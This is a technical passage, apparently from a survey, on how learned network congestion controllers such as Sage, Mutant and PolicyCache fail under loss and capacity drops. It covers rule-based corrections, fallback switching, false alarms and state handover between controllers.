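Sage's 94% shortfall against BBR came on a fast link with intermittent loss. In another scenario, capacity fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. It took 2.5 seconds to get back to 50 packets, 6.3 seconds to reach 100, and more than nine seconds to regain half its earlier window. BBR also cut its window but was back at 827 packets within 50 ms. Over the 50 seconds shown, Sage's window averaged 139 packets and BBR's averaged 1,066.

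BBR's quick rebound may not have been the right response to the drop. In the second after the drop, BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets, which take about 2.6 seconds to cross a 5 Mbps link. Sage's initial cut was reasonable if capacity stayed low. Its clearer fault was recovering slowly when capacity returned. After the longest spell at 5 Mbps, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within a second of the link returning to 150 Mbps, while Sage's took almost two seconds to pass 100.

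Hè and colleagues do not compare these scenarios with Sage's training data, so it is hard to tell whether the scenarios lie outside its training range. The capacity drop probably does, because Sage's training included capacity changes only by a few fixed multiples, whereas here capacity falls thirtyfold and then rises thirtyfold.

Sage's reaction to loss is less clear, especially since Mazilu and colleagues found in the Sussex tests that it resisted random loss. The two findings can be reconciled. Sage's throughput in the Sussex tests was already low without random loss, so loss could reduce it less. Those tests also kept one loss rate for ten seconds at a time, while ReGuard's search can pack losses into short bursts, which look more like an overflowing buffer. If Sage's training data contained such bursts mainly when buffers were full, Sage would have learned to back off in response to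 them.

### Turning failures into rules

ReGuard builds its corrections as follows:

1. Run Sage and the reference controllers through each difficult scenario, and keep the scenarios where the regret is large.
2. Find the states in which the reference did better than Sage, and label each one "back off" or "push harder". If the direction is unclear, label it "abstain".
3. Describe each state by simple conditions, using percentiles from ordinary traces. An example is "loss is in the top 5%".
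4. Find combinations of conditions that predict a label, and store them as rules.

While Sage runs, ReGuard checks the current measurements against the rules. If a rule matches, ReGuard moves Sage's chosen action up or down by a fixed amount; otherwise it leaves the action alone. One rule for raising the action applies when loss is in the top 5%, the RTT is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. Another applies during the slow recovery, when recent loss is low again but the delivery rate is still in the lowest tenth.

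On new scenarios of the same kind, the first set of rules removed 80% of Sage's gap, 85% of Pensieve's and 79% of Park's. Hè and colleagues then ran the search again, this time against the protected controllers, and learned new rules from whatever it found. That is a stricter test, since the search can look for weaknesses the rules missed. The average gaps it found were:

| Rounds of protection | Sage | Park | Pensieve (logarithmic scale) |
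|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% | 33.5% | 4.84 |
| 1 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.24 |
| Unprotected, on ordinary traces | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.09 |

Park's starting gap is ten points smaller here than in the main comparison, and Hè and colleagues do not explain why.

The rules also helped, though unevenly, on difficult scenarios that other search methods had produced. Sage's rules removed 90% and 98.5% of the gap on two such sets. On scenarios from the tool Indago, Pensieve's rules removed only 22% and Park's 36%. On ordinary traces, the rules reduced Sage's small gap by a third. Checking the rules added less than 1 ms to each of Sage's decisions.

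Fine-tuning Sage on the difficult scenarios worked much less well. It recovered only part of the lost throughput on the lossy link, and it widened the gap on ordinary traces from 1.7% to up to about 25%. Hè and colleagues attribute this to shared weights, because training a neural network to be more aggressive in one situation also changes its output in others, whereas a rule acts only where its conditions match.

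However, the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The fine-tuning used records of Sage's own behaviour in the difficult scenarios, which contain many examples of the mistake and few of a good response, while the rules came from comparing Sage with a controller that did well there. Sage originally learned from records of hand-designed controllers, so adding BBR's records from these scenarios would have been a fairer test of retraining.

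Competition between flows is a bigger gap in the evidence. ReGuard's reward has no term for fairness, and its search for Sage's weaknesses included no competing flows. Suppose twenty flows share a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 20 ms and a buffer of 0.2 BDP. The full buffer adds only 4 ms of delay, and each flow gets about 5 Mbps. A sender could measure high loss, a low RTT and a low delivery rate. That combination prompts Sage to send faster, although the link is congested and every flow should slow down.

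### Mutant's choice among existing controllers

The controller in *Mutant* has no rate policy of its own. It chooses among controllers already in the Linux kernel, such as CUBIC, Vegas and BBRv2, and can change its choice every 10 ms. To decide, it predicts the reward from each controller under current conditions and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried:

score = μₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

where μₐ is the predicted reward for controller a, t is the number of decisions so far and nₐ is the number of times it has chosen a. After 1,000 decisions, or ten seconds, a controller it has used 500 times gets a bonus of 0.17, and one it has used ten times gets 1.18. Mutant scales rewards so that the best result seen on the link is about 1, so the rarely used controller gets another trial even if its predicted reward is zero. This is how Mutant finds better options on an unfamiliar link, but each trial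 uses the live connection.

A larger choice of controllers means more of these trials. Of the 11 controllers available, Mutant worked best with six, and its performance fell with more than eight. On live paths within and between continents, Mutant kept throughput high, and its delay was 3.85% lower than BBRv2's and 3.6% lower than the average for Sage, Orca and two other learned controllers. These gains are modest, but Mutant achieved them without the long training that Sage and Orca need.

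Mutant still depends on preparation. Before each test, a separate procedure spent 100 rounds finding the best six controllers for that network, an advantage the controllers it was compared with didn't have. A flow on a new path would have to spend time on this selection or start with one made elsewhere. Mutant also compresses 55 measurements into 16 with a neural network that was itself trained in advance on a particular range of conditions.

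Because the decision interval is short, Mutant may also attribute one controller's results to another if it switches often. On a path with an RTT of 100 ms, the sender makes ten choices before the first acknowledgement shows the effect of any of them. Longer intervals would make attribution clearer but slow the response.

### PolicyCache's learning within a flow

Tian and colleagues designed PolicyCache to start each flow with no trained policy and learn one from that flow alone, so there is no training range for conditions to fall outside. It must learn before the flow ends, which rules out the thousands of updates that a neural network needs. PolicyCache instead uses a decision tree that grows as data arrive, splitting a branch once there are enough examples to be confident that the split is useful.

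Each example comes from a small experiment in which the sender raises its window by 2.5% for one 30 ms interval and lowers it by 2.5% for another. The sender scores both intervals with a formula, adapted from Vivace, that rewards throughput and penalises loss and rising RTT. The higher-scoring direction becomes the correct answer for the network state at the start of the experiment.

PolicyCache has two ways of using these experiments. In its exploration mode it waits for the results of two pairs and moves the window in the direction that won. In its model mode it follows the tree's prediction immediately and uses the results, when they arrive, only to teach and grade the tree. The grade is

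p ← 0.9p + 0.1 × (1 if the tree was right, 0 if it was wrong)

The tree controls the window when its grade, p, is above 0.65, and exploration takes over when p is below that. A tree with a grade of 0.5 gains control after four correct predictions in a row, while one with a perfect grade of 1 loses control after five wrong predictions in a row.

This fallback depends on whether the tree has recently been right, not on whether the network resembles past conditions. Surprisingly, this leaves exploration in control on a steady link, where the sender is already close to the best rate, noise decides which direction scores higher, and the grade settles near 0.5. When Tian and colleagues changed the capacity, one direction became clearly better, and the tree learned this and took over within one to two seconds. The sender reached the new rate significantly faster than with Vivace or exploration alone.

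PolicyCache did well on links where the trained controllers struggled. Between Seoul and London it averaged 1,187 Mbps, compared with 545 for CUBIC, 462 for Vivace and 237 for Orca. BBR was also fast but caused much more delay than PolicyCache. On an emulated satellite link with an RTT of 800 ms and 0.74% random loss, PolicyCache used more than 75% of the capacity. It needed far less processor time than Aurora, Astraea or Orca. Its designers ran these tests themselves, and the test that shows the switching in detail varied only the capacity. The scoring formula uses changes in RTT instead of the minimum RTT, which should help after a route change.

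Short transfers benefit least. A 3 MB file needs only a quarter of a second on a 100 Mbps link, so it would finish before the tree had learned much.

### False alarms and late detection

Congestion controllers make decisions so often that even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent mistaken switches. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary readings and switches to the fallback after three flags in a row. If the errors are independent, that happens about once in 8,000 decisions. A video player that decides every four seconds would switch by mistake about once every nine hours, while a sender that decides every 30 ms would do so about every four minutes. Real errors tend to cluster because successive readings share data, which would make false alarms even more frequent. Canopy's certificates would be even less suitable as an alarm, since at least 29% of decisions failed the check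 in tests of its earlier version, C3, mostly without visible harm.

PolicyCache also switches by mistake. When the tree's predictions are no better than chance, p varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the predictions are independent, p is above 0.65 roughly a tenth of the time, and the tree is in control when it shouldn't be. This does little harm because both modes change the window by the same 2.5%. A mistaken switch between Sage and CUBIC could do much more harm.

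Waiting for several warnings reduces false alarms but delays the response. The harm from that delay depends on the failure. Suppose a link's capacity falls from 100 to 20 Mbps and a rate-based sender, such as Aurora, keeps transmitting at 100. It fills a 250 KB buffer in 25 ms, well before three 30 ms decision intervals have passed. A sender stuck at 8 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link leaves about 1 MB of capacity unused over the same 90 ms, but doesn't harm other flows. It would therefore make sense to respond sooner to signs of overload than to signs of underuse.

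### Oscillation and lost state

A fallback changes the measurements that triggered it. Suppose a learned policy's throughput collapses on a lossy link and the detector switches to BBR. Throughput recovers, the measurements look ordinary again, and the detector switches back to the policy, whose throughput collapses again. Rotman and colleagues describe no rule for returning to Pensieve. A system that never returned to its learned policy could not oscillate, but after one false alarm it would lose the policy's benefit for the rest of the session.

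A minimum time in fallback limits the throughput lost to retrying a failing policy, but it also delays the return to a good policy after a false alarm. With a ten-second minimum, a failing policy that loses half a second of throughput at each return wastes about 5% of the connection's throughput, and a good policy stays out of use for ten seconds after each false alarm.

The new controller also needs information that the old one may not have kept. Take a path with an RTT of 100 ms on which the policy has cut the window from 261 packets to 11, as Sage did, before CUBIC takes over. If CUBIC receives only the current window, it treats 11 packets as its last maximum and needs

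(119 / 0.4)^(1/3) ≈ 6.7 seconds

to reach 130 packets, half the earlier window. If it also receives the old maximum of 261, its curve starts steeply and reaches 130 in about 1.7 seconds. Restarting like a new connection, which doubles its window every round trip, would be faster than either but could overshoot if the capacity really had fallen.

Mutant deals with this by passing the current window to the next controller and saving each controller's other variables until it selects that controller again. This avoids a complete restart, but the saved values can become outdated. For example, if BBR has been inactive for 20 seconds, the link may have changed since its capacity and minimum RTT were saved. ReGuard avoids the handover because Sage stays in control and the rules only adjust its actions.

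### When the fallback does worse

Falling back to CUBIC can reduce throughput even when an alarm correctly detects unfamiliar conditions. Jay and colleagues showed that CUBIC failed to fill a 30 Mbps link with 1% random loss, while their trained policy kept it well used. Suppose another policy, trained without random loss, encounters the same loss rate on a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 20 ms. An alarm would be correct, but if the policy is achieving 60 Mbps, switching to CUBIC cuts throughput to about 7 Mbps.

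A switch helps on average only if

q × G > (1 − q) × H

where q is the share of alarms on which the fallback does better, G is the average gain in those cases and H is the average harm in the others. Novelty detection leaves q unknown, because it measures how strange the inputs are and not which controller would do better. ReGuard and PolicyCache have more direct evidence. ReGuard's rules come from cases in which a reference controller outperformed the policy, and PolicyCache keeps grading its tree against live experiments.

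Rotman and colleagues also had an unusually dependable fallback in BBA, which works well over a wide range of networks. No congestion controller is as safe a choice. CUBIC does badly under random loss, and BBRv3 does badly under heavier loss or just after a jump in base RTT. A sender with both available would still have to select the one that suits the path, using the same ambiguous measurements that caused the policy's errors.
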